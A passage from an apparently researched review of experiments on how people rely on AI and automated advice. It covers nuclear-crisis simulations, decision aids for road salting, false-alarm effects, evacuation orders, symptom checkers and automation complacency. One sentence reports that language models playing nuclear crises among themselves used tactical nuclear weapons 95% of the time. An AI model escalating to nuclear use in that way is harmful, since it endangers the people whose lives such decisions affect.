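The experiment closest to Petrov's situation comes from an undergraduate thesis, Tao's *AI-nuclear integration*. Tao gave 113 people five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, participants had under two minutes to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea would launch nuclear weapons, and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

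In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not suggest a high risk. Two of the three groups also saw an assessment, supposedly from a language model trained on military data, that put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended a first strike. The AI had performed well in all four earlier crises for one of these groups, but for the other it had once given an absurdly high estimate in a low-risk crisis.

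| Group | Launched a first strike in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI with no earlier failure | 31.4% |
| AI with one earlier failure | 9.1% |

The percentages match 3 people out of 34, 11 out of 35, and 4 out of 44, so the main result depends on about eight extra launches. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and the study again had no human adviser for comparison. The result still matters because participants had their own evidence against the advice, while the drone operators had only an uncertain memory.

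A launch probability of 67% does not by itself justify a first strike. If the strike would prevent only half of the expected loss, the cost-loss model gives 0.67 × 0.5, or about 0.34. Striking would then be worthwhile only if it did less than about a third of the harm of a North Korean attack, counting everyone the strike killed and any retaliation it provoked. The recommendation to strike therefore rested on an unstated judgment about how much harm a strike would prevent and cause. Participants typically chose to strike once their own estimate of the risk passed about 61%, and the reliable AI raised those estimates, so at least some participants seem to have believed the AI's estimate as well as followed its advice.

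One visible failure brought launches back to the level of the group without AI. Tao treats this as a promising way to train officers. But the AI's warning in the fifth crisis was wrong, so the experiment can't show whether the same people would also have dismissed a correct one. If they would have, the training would lead officers to dismiss correct warnings as well as false ones.

Language models have also played such crises among themselves. In the games reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), they used tactical nuclear weapons 95% of the time, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*. No human took advice in those games, so they don't show whether an officer would follow such a model's advice.

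### Whether higher stakes make people more careful

People might think harder before taking an AI's advice to go to war in real life than in a game. The experiments on decisions to kill can't test this, because all participants read about the same grave stakes. Other researchers have varied the stakes, but only with small amounts of money.

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked 85 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, before and after seeing an AI's verdict. Some workers received fixed pay, while the others started with a possible bonus and lost part of it for each mistake. On half of the reviews, each mistake cost them 80 cents of a $2 bonus, so three mistakes used up the whole bonus. On the rest, each mistake cost only 10 cents of a $1 bonus.

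When 80 cents was at stake, workers who were initially wrong switched to correct advice more often than those on fixed pay. The difference was statistically significant but tiny (0.023 on a scale with a maximum of 1). They were no better than the fixed-pay group at resisting wrong advice, and workers with 10 cents at stake were slightly worse. Workers who could lose money also changed their answers more often overall (16.3% of decisions against 11.6%), so some of the improvement may come from following more advice, whether it was right or wrong.

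Accuracy stayed at 48% to 49% whatever the pay. The workers were guessing, and the researchers had chosen reviews on which the AI was wrong half the time, so taking more care could hardly improve accuracy. In a second experiment with 76 workers, the researchers added highlighted words to explain the AI's verdicts, and the benefit of higher stakes was no longer significant.

People can also show care by declining to answer, which is often the safest response when a mistake is irreversible. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested this willingness in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about obscure visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the cartoon *Momo*, and chose an AI model that nearly always got them wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In some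 conditions, they earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b (repeat of 1a) | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 (reminder of pay at every question) | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 (reminder of pay at every question) | Yes | 41% | 8% |
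| 4 (AI answer appears unasked) | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 (AI answer appears unasked) | Yes | 39% | 7% |

When people were not paid for accuracy, those with the AI got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for those without it. Some people with the AI must have given up answers they would have got right alone, since the group answered more questions but got fewer right.

Payment helped a little in the third experiment. It reduced how often people consulted the AI from 5.3 to 4.5 times out of six, and raised correct answers among those with the AI from 11% to 16%. But people with the AI still answered wrongly about 76% of the time and lost around 6 cents a question on average. People without it were wrong about 32% of the time and lost half a cent.

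Under these payments, answering is worthwhile when a person is more than 50% sure. In the second experiment, which measured confidence, people who had access to the AI and could earn or lose money rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100. They were acting sensibly on a false belief, much like the drone operators who thought the robot could see. This may be why raising the stakes had so little effect, since someone already convinced that the adviser is right has no obvious reason to be more careful when a mistake would cost more.

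Marcoccia and colleagues picked questions that the AI would get wrong, so they could not test whether people decline as rarely when its advice is usually good, in which case declining less would often be an improvement. Losses of 10 or 80 cents also cannot show how people behave when lives are at stake. Tao gives reasons to expect either more or less automation bias in a real crisis. Leaders might put in more effort and be more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than survey volunteers. But stress and time pressure impair judgment, and officers who have seen a system work for years may trust it far more than someone who has seen it work four times.

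### When other people bear the cost

The people who would die in a mistaken attack are rarely the ones who take the advice. Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, tested AI advice in a game in which one player's choice affects another's earnings. They had described the design in *Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck, Klingbeil and Grützner, 2023). One player decides whether to keep a sum of money or hand it to a partner, in which case it triples and the partner either keeps everything or returns half. In one round, the player receives advice based on the partner's past behaviour, supposedly from either an AI or an expert.

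A player who hands over 10 points gets back 15 if the partner shares and nothing otherwise, so handing them over has the higher expected value if the partner is more than two-thirds likely to share. If bad advice persuades the player to keep the points when the partner would have shared, the partner loses more than the player, missing out on 15 points rather than 5.

Klingbeil and colleagues found that just knowing advice came from an AI made people rely on it too much. They followed it even when it contradicted the available evidence and their own assessment, which often left them and others worse off. This conflicts somewhat with the aircraft study, where the AI label made little difference, possibly because players in Klingbeil's study couldn't check whether a stranger would share, whereas people in the aircraft study could compare a plane's shape with a guide, even if part of the plane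 was hidden.

The result shows that a cost to others does not stop people from following bad advice. It does not show whether people become more careless when others pay, because the players who took bad advice also lost money. Testing that would require two versions of the game that differ only in who loses money.

Advice seems to have less influence on decisions about how much other people's interests should count. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person, and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed how much they decided to give. These participants knew the relevant facts and only had to decide what they wanted, whereas participants in the drone and film tasks were unsure of a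 fact and the AI seemed able to supply it. A recommendation to attack combines a factual claim with a judgment about how much different people's lives count, and people may accept the factual claim more readily than the judgment.

### Advice about how much risk to take

None of these experiments tested AI advice about gambles with known odds, like those in the research on probability weighting. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. In this study, 400 South Korean employees divided an imaginary pension among eleven investments, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each then saw an AI recommendation for either a cautious portfolio or a riskier one, and could revise their choice.

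About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into people's final portfolios. For example, if one AI had advised putting 20% into risky funds and another 60%, their users' final allocations would have differed by roughly 15 percentage points. Most participants (81%) revised their portfolios, and those who did moved about halfway towards the advice on average. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference. The riskier advice raised both expected returns and risk, but neither recommendation detectably improved people's returns relative to the risk they took.

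A saver can follow a recommendation partway, but an officer must either launch a missile or not. Suppose an officer in Tao's fifth crisis thinks there is a 10% chance of attack and the AI estimates 67%. If he moves 37% of the way towards the AI's estimate, his own rises to 31%, far below the 61% at which participants tended to launch. He would have to move about 90% of the way to reach 61%. So if the participants who launched started from low estimates, they must have adopted the AI's figure almost completely. Many others could have raised their estimates in response to the AI without launching. An experiment that records only who launches would miss these increases, which could still matter if the crisis got worse.

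### From even odds to rare disasters

Half of the photographs in the drone task showed enemies. If the robot had really been right 70% of the time, a verdict of "enemy" alone would have made an enemy 70% likely, and following it would have been reasonable for anyone with only a vague memory of the picture. The same accuracy would justify a very different response if attacks were rare. If the chance of a nuclear attack tonight is 1 in 10,000, a warning from a system that is right about 70% of attacks and 70% of nights without one raises that chance only to about 1 in 4,300.

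Following the adviser because "it is usually right" is sensible in the first case but starts a war in the second. The drone and aircraft experiments can't show whether people would notice the difference, because participants never had to combine the advice with a low base rate. People's mistakes with medical tests suggest that many would not. But someone who knows how rare nuclear attacks are might demand much more evidence than a student trying to remember a tick mark. The reversal rates of 58% and 67% are therefore poor predictors of how often a real officer would launch on a machine's advice.

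Holbrook's participants also made twelve decisions in one sitting, and the robot contradicted them on six. An early-warning officer may go years without a serious disagreement with the system, so when one comes, it is likely to seem far more significant than it did to the participants.

The tendency to assume that an untested adviser is skilled seems more likely to carry over, because it appeared in experiments with robots, film questions and imaginary police work, and it doesn't depend on the odds. It could be even stronger with a real military system, because the system would have an official endorsement and its users could rarely check it.

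Researchers can test how people respond to false alarms without waiting for a rare event, because most alarms from such systems are false. They could repeat Tao's fifth crisis and tell participants that only 1 in 1,000 similar alarms has preceded an attack. The share who still launched would show how often people follow a machine's recommendation despite a base rate they have just read.

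## Experiments on advice to take precautions against unlikely losses

A needless precaution usually just wastes money, whereas an attack based on bad advice can kill people. With precautions, the greater danger is that people ignore good advice, and in experiments they often do. In most of these experiments an algorithm gives the advice, but participants lose only virtual dollars or tokens, and the events are not especially rare. Evacuation orders concern real catastrophes, but they come from officials rather than algorithms.

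### The road-salting task

Roulston, Bolton and colleagues devised the road-salting game in *A laboratory study of the benefits of including uncertainty information*. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) published the main finding from their own version in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, and LeClerc's dissertation gives the details.

The game lasts 120 virtual nights. Each night, the player reads a forecast of the low temperature, either salts for $1,000 or risks the $6,000 penalty, and then sees the actual temperature. Some players also have a decision aid that advises salting at or above the 17% threshold. LeClerc told these players that the aid took account of the forecast, the uncertainty and the costs, but did not tell them its threshold.

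He judged each decision by its expected cost, not by whether it froze that night, so luck made no difference.

The players were psychology students, mostly about 19 years old, who took part for course credit and a chance to win a few dollars. They earned $1 for every $1,000 they had left above $24,000, the amount that remained if they salted every night. This rewarded gambling to some extent, because students who took no risks earned nothing, and those who fell below $24,000 had no more pay to lose. Many students had used up their budget by the end of the last virtual month, so LeClerc left that month out of his main comparisons.

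### What advice and probabilities changed

In the first experiment, 304 students each saw one of four kinds of forecast. One kind gave only the expected low temperature. The others each added either the aid's recommendation, the percentage chance of frost, or the same chance as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"). The temperature forecasts were off by about 3°F on average for half of the nights and by about 6.5°F for the other half.

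| Forecast | Expected cost above the minimum, per night | Left roads unsalted at 17–23% | Salted needlessly at 10–16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 51% | 30% |
| With recommendation | $293 | 51% | 22% |
| With percentage | $223 | 65% | 10% |
| With frequency | $205 | 54% | 21% |

These figures come from the 150 students who saw the more accurate forecasts first. Anyone who followed the aid every night would have had an excess cost of zero. Students with the aid averaged $293, not detectably better than students who saw only the temperature. Both groups that saw a probability did significantly better than the temperature-only group and also trusted the forecasts more.

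However, probabilities did not help just above the threshold. At a 17% to 23% chance of frost, students who saw the percentage left the roads unsalted more often than those who saw only the temperature. Students' descriptions of their strategies suggest that some set their own threshold too high. The minority who mentioned a probability threshold put it at about 31% on average if they had seen percentages, and at about 27 in 100 if they had seen frequencies. Someone who salts only at 31% or above makes the right choice at 12% and 45%, but the wrong one at 20%. Only two students mentioned comparing the cost of salt with the penalty.

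The same students could do better overall because errors near the threshold add little to the expected cost. Leaving the roads unsalted adds $200 when the chance of frost is 20% and $1,700 when it is 45%.

The less accurate forecasts came with a 26% to 51% chance of frost, so the aid recommended salting every night. On comparable nights, students without probabilities salted less often when the forecasts became less accurate (58% of the time, down from 63%), while students with probabilities salted more often (72%, up from 64%). But among students who saw the less accurate forecasts first, no format did detectably better than another. The advantage of probabilities therefore depends on the half of the sample that saw the more accurate forecasts first, and it may disappear when people start with less accurate ones.

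*Decisions With Uncertainty* describes research of this kind as encouraging because it compares people who have uncertainty information with people who don't, rather than with a rational standard. The students look worse when compared with even a very simple strategy, such as salting every night without reading the forecast. That strategy costs $1,000 a night, and all four groups averaged more.

### Explaining the recommendation

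The students may have ignored the aid because they didn't know how it worked. In a second experiment, with 169 students, LeClerc gave one group the calculation behind the 17% threshold. He told another that following the advice would benefit them in the long run, even though they would sometimes salt on nights that did not freeze, and compared this to tossing a coin many times. A third group got the advice without an explanation, and a fourth got only the temperature.

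Neither explanation detectably improved trust or expected cost, which averaged between $1,074 and $1,094 a night in all four groups. The advice did reduce errors near the threshold. When the chance of frost was 10% to 23%, students chose wrongly 41% of the time without advice, 35% with advice alone, and 34% with advice and the calculation. These errors add little to the expected cost, so correcting some of them hardly changed the average.

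Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found much the same in a similar game at another university. They explained to some students how the advice followed from the cost, the loss and its probability. This slightly reduced the effect of false alarms but did not significantly change how often students made the better choice.

### Why good advice was usually a false alarm

On the 60 nights with more accurate forecasts, LeClerc's aid recommended salting 42 times, but frost occurred on only 17 of those nights. The other 25 recommendations, about 60%, were false alarms, although all of them were correct given the probabilities. This false-alarm rate was below the maximum of 5 in 6 for a 17% threshold because the chance of frost was often well above 17%.

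LeClerc reports that students followed the advice for about three nights on average before abandoning it. Three nights are far too few to judge the advice, because if the chance of frost is 17% each night, there is a 57% chance that none of the three will freeze.

Students who abandoned the aid did not start doing the opposite of what it recommended. Students who weren't shown probabilities still salted on 70% of the nights when they should have, whether or not they had the aid. They seem to have relied on their own reading of the temperature forecast. The forecast may also have made the aid look wrong, because it was usually a few degrees above freezing even when the aid advised salting.

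### Fewer warnings or more information

Roulston and Smith had suggested that forecasters might do better by warning less often, so that people take each warning more seriously. In their model, the share of people who act on a warning rises with p, the probability from which the forecaster issues one. Suppose that this share equals p, that forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and that the precaution costs almost nothing. The loss that warnings prevent is then proportional to:

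p × (1 − p²)

The first factor is the share of people who act, and the second is the share of disasters that come with a warning, which falls as the threshold rises. The product is greatest when the threshold p is 1/√3, or about 58%. If everyone obeyed the warnings, the best threshold would be close to zero. The UK Met Office used a similar threshold to the model's 58% for its early warnings, 60%. But the model is of little use for rare disasters, because high-probability forecasts of them almost never occur. If people are also very intolerant of false alarms, choosing the best threshold cuts the expected cost by less than 5%.

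LeClerc tested the idea with 388 students over 60 nights, 18 of which froze. He lowered the penalty to $5,000, which made 20% the best threshold for salting, and varied the chance of frost at which the aid began recommending it. Some students saw only the recommendation and the temperature, while others also saw the chance of frost.

| Aid recommends salting from | Recommendations to salt | False alarms | Frosts without a warning | Expected cost per night, advice only | Expected cost per night, advice and probability |
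|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

A further group with only the temperature forecast also had an expected cost of $1,084.

False alarms made people less willing to follow later warnings, which is known as a cry-wolf effect. Students followed the aid less when its warnings started at 10% than when they started at 20%. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) report that very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), they described false alarms as "a subtle contributing factor" to people's failure to heed warnings.

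Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% had no detectable effect on compliance, trust or the quality of decisions. This was a weak test of Roulston and Smith's suggestion, because the share of warnings that were false fell only from 64% to 60%, and few students could have noticed such a small change.

LeClerc measured compliance as how much more often students who saw the aid's advice made the choice it recommended than students who never saw it. With advice alone, compliance was 11% at the 20% threshold and about zero at the 40% threshold. This drop may have come from the aid's advice not to salt. At the 40% threshold, the aid gave that advice on 45 nights, and it froze on 11 of them.

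Across both formats, trust in the aid rose from 2.3 to 2.8 on a six-point scale as the threshold went from 10% to 40%, even though the aid with the 40% threshold gave the worst advice. Following it every night would have cost $70,000, compared with $55,000 for the aid with the 20% threshold. Users' stated trust is therefore poor evidence that a warning system is well designed.

Adding the probability helped more than any change of threshold. At the 20% threshold, it cut the expected cost by $59 a night and raised the compliance figure from 11% to 20%. The increase in trust was not quite statistically significant. However, students who looked only at the probability would often have made the choice the aid recommended, so some of the extra compliance may have had nothing to do with the aid. The experiment could not test this because no group saw the probability without the advice.

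### Advice that goes against the default

Bolton and Katok's results help explain when a bare recommendation works. In their main study, 240 students played 100 rounds, deciding in each whether to pay for protection against a loss of 100 tokens. The probability of the loss changed from round to round but averaged 50%. Protection cost 75 tokens for half of the students and 25 for the rest. Students who knew only the average probability did better to take the risk when protection cost 75 tokens and to pay when it cost 25. "Default" here means the choice that is better on average. The table gives the share of rounds in which students made the better choice, given that round's probability.

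| Better choice in that round | No forecast | Recommendation | Probability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default: take the risk (protection costs 75) | 77% | 86% | 81% | 83% |
| Default: pay (protection costs 25) | 70% | 87% | 78% | 83% |
| Departure: pay 75 | 22% | 62% | 88% | 82% |
| Departure: take the risk rather than pay 25 | 28% | 68% | 94% | 91% |

Recommendations clearly helped in this game, unlike in LeClerc's first experiment. This is probably because students without a recommendation had no forecast, while LeClerc's students always had a temperature forecast.

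A recommendation worked better than a probability when students should have kept to the default, but much worse when they should have departed from it. The more false alarms students had seen, the less willing they were to depart from the default, and this effect was stronger for those who had only a recommendation.

Reluctance to pay can't explain the pattern, because students followed advice to keep their money (68%) only slightly more often than advice to spend it (62%). The share of false alarms can't explain it either. Bolton and Katok's benchmarks imply that the probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If so, false alarms made up about one in eight recommendations to pay 75 tokens and about three in eight recommendations to pay 25 tokens, yet students followed the recommendations to pay 25 tokens more often (87% versus 62%).

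People's response seems to depend more on whether the advice agrees with what they would do without it. Most people do nothing about a rare disaster unless something prompts them, so they are likely to resist advice to act even if false alarms are uncommon. And because the disaster is rare, almost all the warnings they do get are false alarms.

### Evacuation orders

People also often disregard advice when their lives are at risk. LeClerc cites figures for several American hurricanes, and Harvard Gazette's *Amid Hurricane Milton’s devastation, a sliver of good news* (2024) gives a more recent figure.

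| Hurricane | Share of residents who evacuated |
|---|---|
| Hugo (1989) and Andrew (1992) | 42% of those under mandatory orders |
| Floyd (1999) | 64% |
| Ike (2008) | About 60% of those under mandatory orders |
| Sandy (2012) | 33% in New York's low-lying Zone A |
| Milton (2024) | 80–90% in some mandatory zones on the coast |

Before Hurricane Ike, officials warned that residents who stayed faced "certain death". The high figure for Milton may partly reflect people's experience of the deadly Hurricane Ian, which struck Florida two years earlier. Further inland, 45% to 50% left.

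Some people who stay have not rejected the advice to evacuate, because they did not know about it. *Awareness and Action* (2025), a study of the response to Hurricane Ian, found that 44% of respondents under an evacuation order were unaware of it. Staying can also be reasonable. The Harvard Gazette reports that people in fortified buildings and people with pets are more likely to stay. A strong building lowers the probability of harm, and a pet makes leaving harder, so the same order can be good advice for one household and poor advice for another.

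Part of an evacuation order's effect seems to come from its being mandatory. Gellman et al. (2024) estimate that people's willingness to pay for evacuation is nearly twice as high under a mandatory order as under a voluntary order or none. They found no demographic group in which a voluntary order made a detectable difference. A recommendation from a decision aid is more like a voluntary order, because users are free to ignore it.

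The evidence that false alarms cause people to stay is mixed. LeClerc cites hurricane research that found most people who evacuate unnecessarily would evacuate again. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes the town of Carnation, where the evacuation alarm has sounded repeatedly. One person said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real because "I just don't trust it anymore". But the mayor, who drove to the evacuation site each time, said nobody else came. If that was true from the first alarm, earlier false alarms can't fully explain why people stayed.

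### A medical app that always disagreed

Kopka, Schmieding and colleagues (2022), in *Determinants of Laypersons’ Trust in Medical Decision Aids*, found far more deference. They asked 494 Americans without professional medical training whether a man with itchy, scaly skin between his toes needed to see a health professional or could treat himself. A mock symptom-checker app then contradicted each person's answer, and they answered again.

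Overall, 77.7% of participants switched to the app's answer. The figure was 76.5% when the app's advice was more urgent than their own view and 79.7% when it was less urgent, a difference that could be due to chance. Nineteen of the 34 people who had said they were 100% certain still switched. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see a doctor's picture, an AI icon or a company logo on the screen, and this made no detectable difference either.

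The man had athlete's foot, which people can treat themselves, although seeing a doctor would also be reasonable. Neither answer was dangerous, and participants had only a £0.18 bonus at stake. The trial therefore can't show whether people would accept an app's reassurance about chest pain as readily.

In field studies that Kopka and colleagues cite, real patients relied on advice less than the trial's participants did and behaved more like residents under evacuation orders. In one study, only a minority of the people whom a symptom checker had sent to an emergency department went. In another, most patients who used a symptom checker in a clinic's waiting room kept their own view of how urgent their case was.

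### Possible reasons for the difference

One possible reason is feedback. Kopka's participants made a single decision and never saw the result, while LeClerc's students saw the temperature every night and typically gave up on the aid after about three nights. The students may have been as willing to follow advice at first as the people in the medical trial, then lost that willingness as false alarms accumulated. This would fit the evidence that people underweight rare losses when they learn from experience.

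A single false alarm may be enough to weaken people's response to later warnings. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers who had received a false warning of an approaching emergency vehicle were slower to move over at a later event than drivers who had received only true warnings. A second false warning made no further difference. If the first false alarm has most of the effect, the exact rate afterwards should matter less, which could explain why LeClerc's students reacted so little to a change from 64% to 60%. It could also help explain why some driving-simulator studies, noted in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates.

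Mackie (2023), in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, writes that a single false alarm usually does not reduce people's response to the next warning if they understand why it happened. Residents who learn why a particular storm turned away have reason to believe that the warning was sound when officials gave it. LeClerc's students were told only that some warnings would turn out to be unnecessary, and that didn't help.

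Expertise is another possible reason. People may defer to an app about a rash because they know little medicine, but feel able to judge the weather themselves. The evidence for this is thin. Participants in the medical trial were less likely to switch if they felt certain, but neither first-aid training nor skill at finding health information online detectably changed how often they switched. In the study of emergency vehicles, driving experience made no difference. None of these studies compared laypeople with professionals who manage such risks.

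People may also resist advice when they have to pay for following it. Sending an imaginary patient to the doctor costs the participant nothing, whereas the students bought salt from their own budgets, and families who evacuate pay for travel and often for lodging. This could explain why real patients ignored advice to go to an emergency department. In Bolton and Katok's game, however, it made little difference whether following the advice meant spending money or saving it. To settle the question, researchers would have to change only who pays, for example by having the town buy the salt instead of the player's company.

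### Probabilities far below 10%

In LeClerc's first two experiments, the chance of frost stayed between 10% and 51%, and in the false-alarm experiment its lowest value was 8%. It froze on about two in five of the nights when the aid recommended salting, so students who ignored good advice often suffered the consequences within days, yet many still ignored it. A plant manager who ignores advice about a 1 in 1,000 accident would get far less corrective feedback from experience.

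Telling the manager the probability might help him less than it helped the students. They benefited mainly on nights when the chance of frost was well above the threshold and the number looked alarming. When the chance was just above the threshold, students who saw a percentage took fewer precautions than those who saw only a temperature. The manager's 1 in 1,000 chance may also look too small to worry about, even though it is ten times his threshold.

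On the other hand, a manager may take a real $10 million accident more seriously than a student takes a virtual $6,000 fine. Most residents of some coastal zones left before Hurricane Milton, despite the expense. But they had a mandatory order, an approaching storm and recent memories of Ian, while the manager may have only a recommendation on a screen and a plant that has never had an accident.

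## Reliance on an adviser that is almost always right

The students who managed icy roads soon stopped relying on a decision aid whose warnings were often false alarms. The opposite danger arises with a system that people have never known to be wrong. The rare event is then the system's own error, such as a missed cancer, and users may have stopped checking by the time it happens. The experiments on this problem use automated advisers, but most of them fail far more often than a good real one, and participants lose little or nothing when they miss a failure.

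### What a clean record can show

Suppose a system has told the plant manager 1,000 times that a job was safe to start, and has been right every time. If it fails with probability q in each case, and the cases are independent, the chance of a clean record over n cases is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound on q is the failure rate at which such a record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05

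The solution is very close to q = 3 / n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 1,000 cases, the bound is 0.3%, or about 1 failure in 333 cases.

If a failure would cost $10 million, the manager might tolerate a failure rate of 1 in a million, an expected loss of $10 per job. The bound is 3,000 times as high, and at that rate he would lose $30,000 per job on average. To bring the bound down to 1 in a million, he would need about 3 million cases without a failure, which would take more than 8,000 years at one case a day.

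The system may be much better than the bound, but the record can't show it:

| True failure rate | Chance of 1,000 cases without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% |
| 1 in 333 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% |

The record practically rules out a failure rate of 1 in 100. But a system that fails once in 10,000 cases would probably have the same clean record as one that meets the manager's standard of one failure in a million.

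Aviation has even stricter standards. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) puts the requirement for civil avionics at about one catastrophic fault in a billion. Regulators count in flight hours, so showing that a system meets the requirement from its record alone would take 3 billion hours without such a fault. Engineers therefore need other evidence, such as design analysis and tests of each part.

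Adding a second system helps less when the two tend to fail on the same cases, as systems that share a sensor or learned from similar data do. Two systems that each fail in 1 case in 1,000 will fail together only once in a million cases if their failures are independent. If their failures overlap, the joint failure rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000. The bound also holds only if the system stays the same, so after a software update the manager has to judge how much of the old record still applies.

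### Ordinary cases and the unusual one

Suppose each morning has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a stuck valve that would make starting the job disastrous, and nothing else ever goes wrong. There is a 37% chance that no valve sticks in 1,000 mornings, in which case a system that always answered "safe" would have a perfect record. If one valve stuck and the system caught it, the manager has only one relevant case, and the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate at which the system misses stuck valves is 95%.

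People's trust seems to depend on which cases they see. Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues (*In Automation We Trust*, 2020) had participants check 25 images that a simulated classifier had labelled, then judge its labels on further images. Participants who began with only images on which the classifier was highly confident later changed significantly fewer labels and trusted the classifier more. Changing fewer labels doesn't necessarily mean making worse decisions, and nothing was at stake. But a system's users also mostly see easy cases, and may carry the trust they gain there into a hard case.

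### Watching for a failure

In 2009 an altimeter failed on Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, and the plane crashed, killing nine people. Iuzzolino and colleagues say the pilots' reliance on the autopilot may have contributed to the crash. Psychologists call poor monitoring of a trusted system "complacency" and have studied it mostly with simulated flights.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while catching any malfunctions that an automated monitoring routine missed. For some, the share the routine caught stayed the same for four half-hour sessions, at either a high or a low level. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than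 people whose routine varied. When monitoring was their only task, people were very good at noticing failures, whatever the routine's reliability.

The routine in that experiment failed repeatedly. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) tested a more realistic case, in which the system failed only once over three sessions, to see whether people would notice. Participants again flew a simulated aircraft while watching its displays. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired their monitoring, which got worse as they gained experience with the system. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004), a dissertation on the same question, also found that people who trusted the automation more monitored it less well.

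Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment that measured errors of omission and commission. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched four gauges and a map. Over eight trials of about eight minutes each, they had to press a button in response to 100 events. Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The experimenters had told these students that the aid was imperfect but that the gauges and map were always right.

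| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the events that the aid failed to announce | 2.44 of 6 (41%) | 0.18 of 6 (3%) |
| Followed the wrong instructions | 3.92 of 6 (65%) | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Only one student with the aid followed none of its six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six. Even so, students with the aid did better overall than those without it, missing about 2.3 more unannounced events but making roughly seven fewer other mistakes. By these figures, the aid did more harm than good only if missing an unannounced event was more than three times as harmful as another mistake. That is quite possible when the system fails in exactly the unusual cases that are most dangerous. People are better off with the system if the cases it misses are no worse than the rest, even if it makes them complacent.

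### Why people stop checking

Checking less can be sensible. A check that would reveal any failure is worth making when the system's failure rate is above the cost-loss ratio. Suppose it takes $50 of the manager's time to check whether a job is safe. If a failure would cost $5,000, he should check only if the system fails more than once in 100 cases, so after 1,000 clean cases he can reasonably stop. If a failure would cost $10 million, he should check unless the system fails less than once in 200,000 cases, and 1,000 clean cases are too few to justify stopping.

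People might also stop checking without deciding to, because other tasks take up their attention. Or they might treat a failure they have never experienced as if it couldn't happen, as people do with other rare losses they learn about from experience.

Much of the evidence fits all three explanations. Bailey's participants monitored less well as they gained experience, which is what a rational person would do as the adviser's record grew, but attention could also fade over the same period. Parasuraman and colleagues' participants monitored well when they had nothing else to do. That suggests that tasks compete for attention, but it could also be a rational choice, because someone with no other task gives up almost nothing by checking.

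The difference between the constant-reliability and changing-reliability groups is harder to explain as rational. Some people in the constant group had a routine that missed many malfunctions, and a rational person would have watched it closely. Inexperience with failures is also an unlikely explanation, because these people's routine failed often. Attention explains the result better, since a change in reliability may prompt people to look again.

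Skitka's students thought, on average, that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and they were equally pessimistic about its instructions. So a belief that the aid was nearly perfect doesn't explain why they overlooked its failures. Checking less also had no obvious benefit for them, since they tracked the target no better than students without the aid and reported the same effort. However, they had little reason to care about mistakes, because they took part only to meet a course requirement.

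The pessimism of Skitka's students doesn't fully rule out underweighting. In Barron and Ursino's experiment, most students overestimated the chance of a rare loss and still chose as if it hardly mattered. Skitka's students may likewise have known that the aid was often wrong without acting on it. To separate this from inattention, researchers could record whether people who follow the aid have looked at the gauge.

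Attention is the explanation with the strongest support overall. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* gives it a central role in both complacency and automation bias. It concludes that both affect experts as well as novices, that simple practice doesn't eliminate complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. People may be concentrating on something else rather than letting their minds wander. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* tested whether more reliable automation makes minds wander more and found no such link, although with 16 participants it could easily have missed one.

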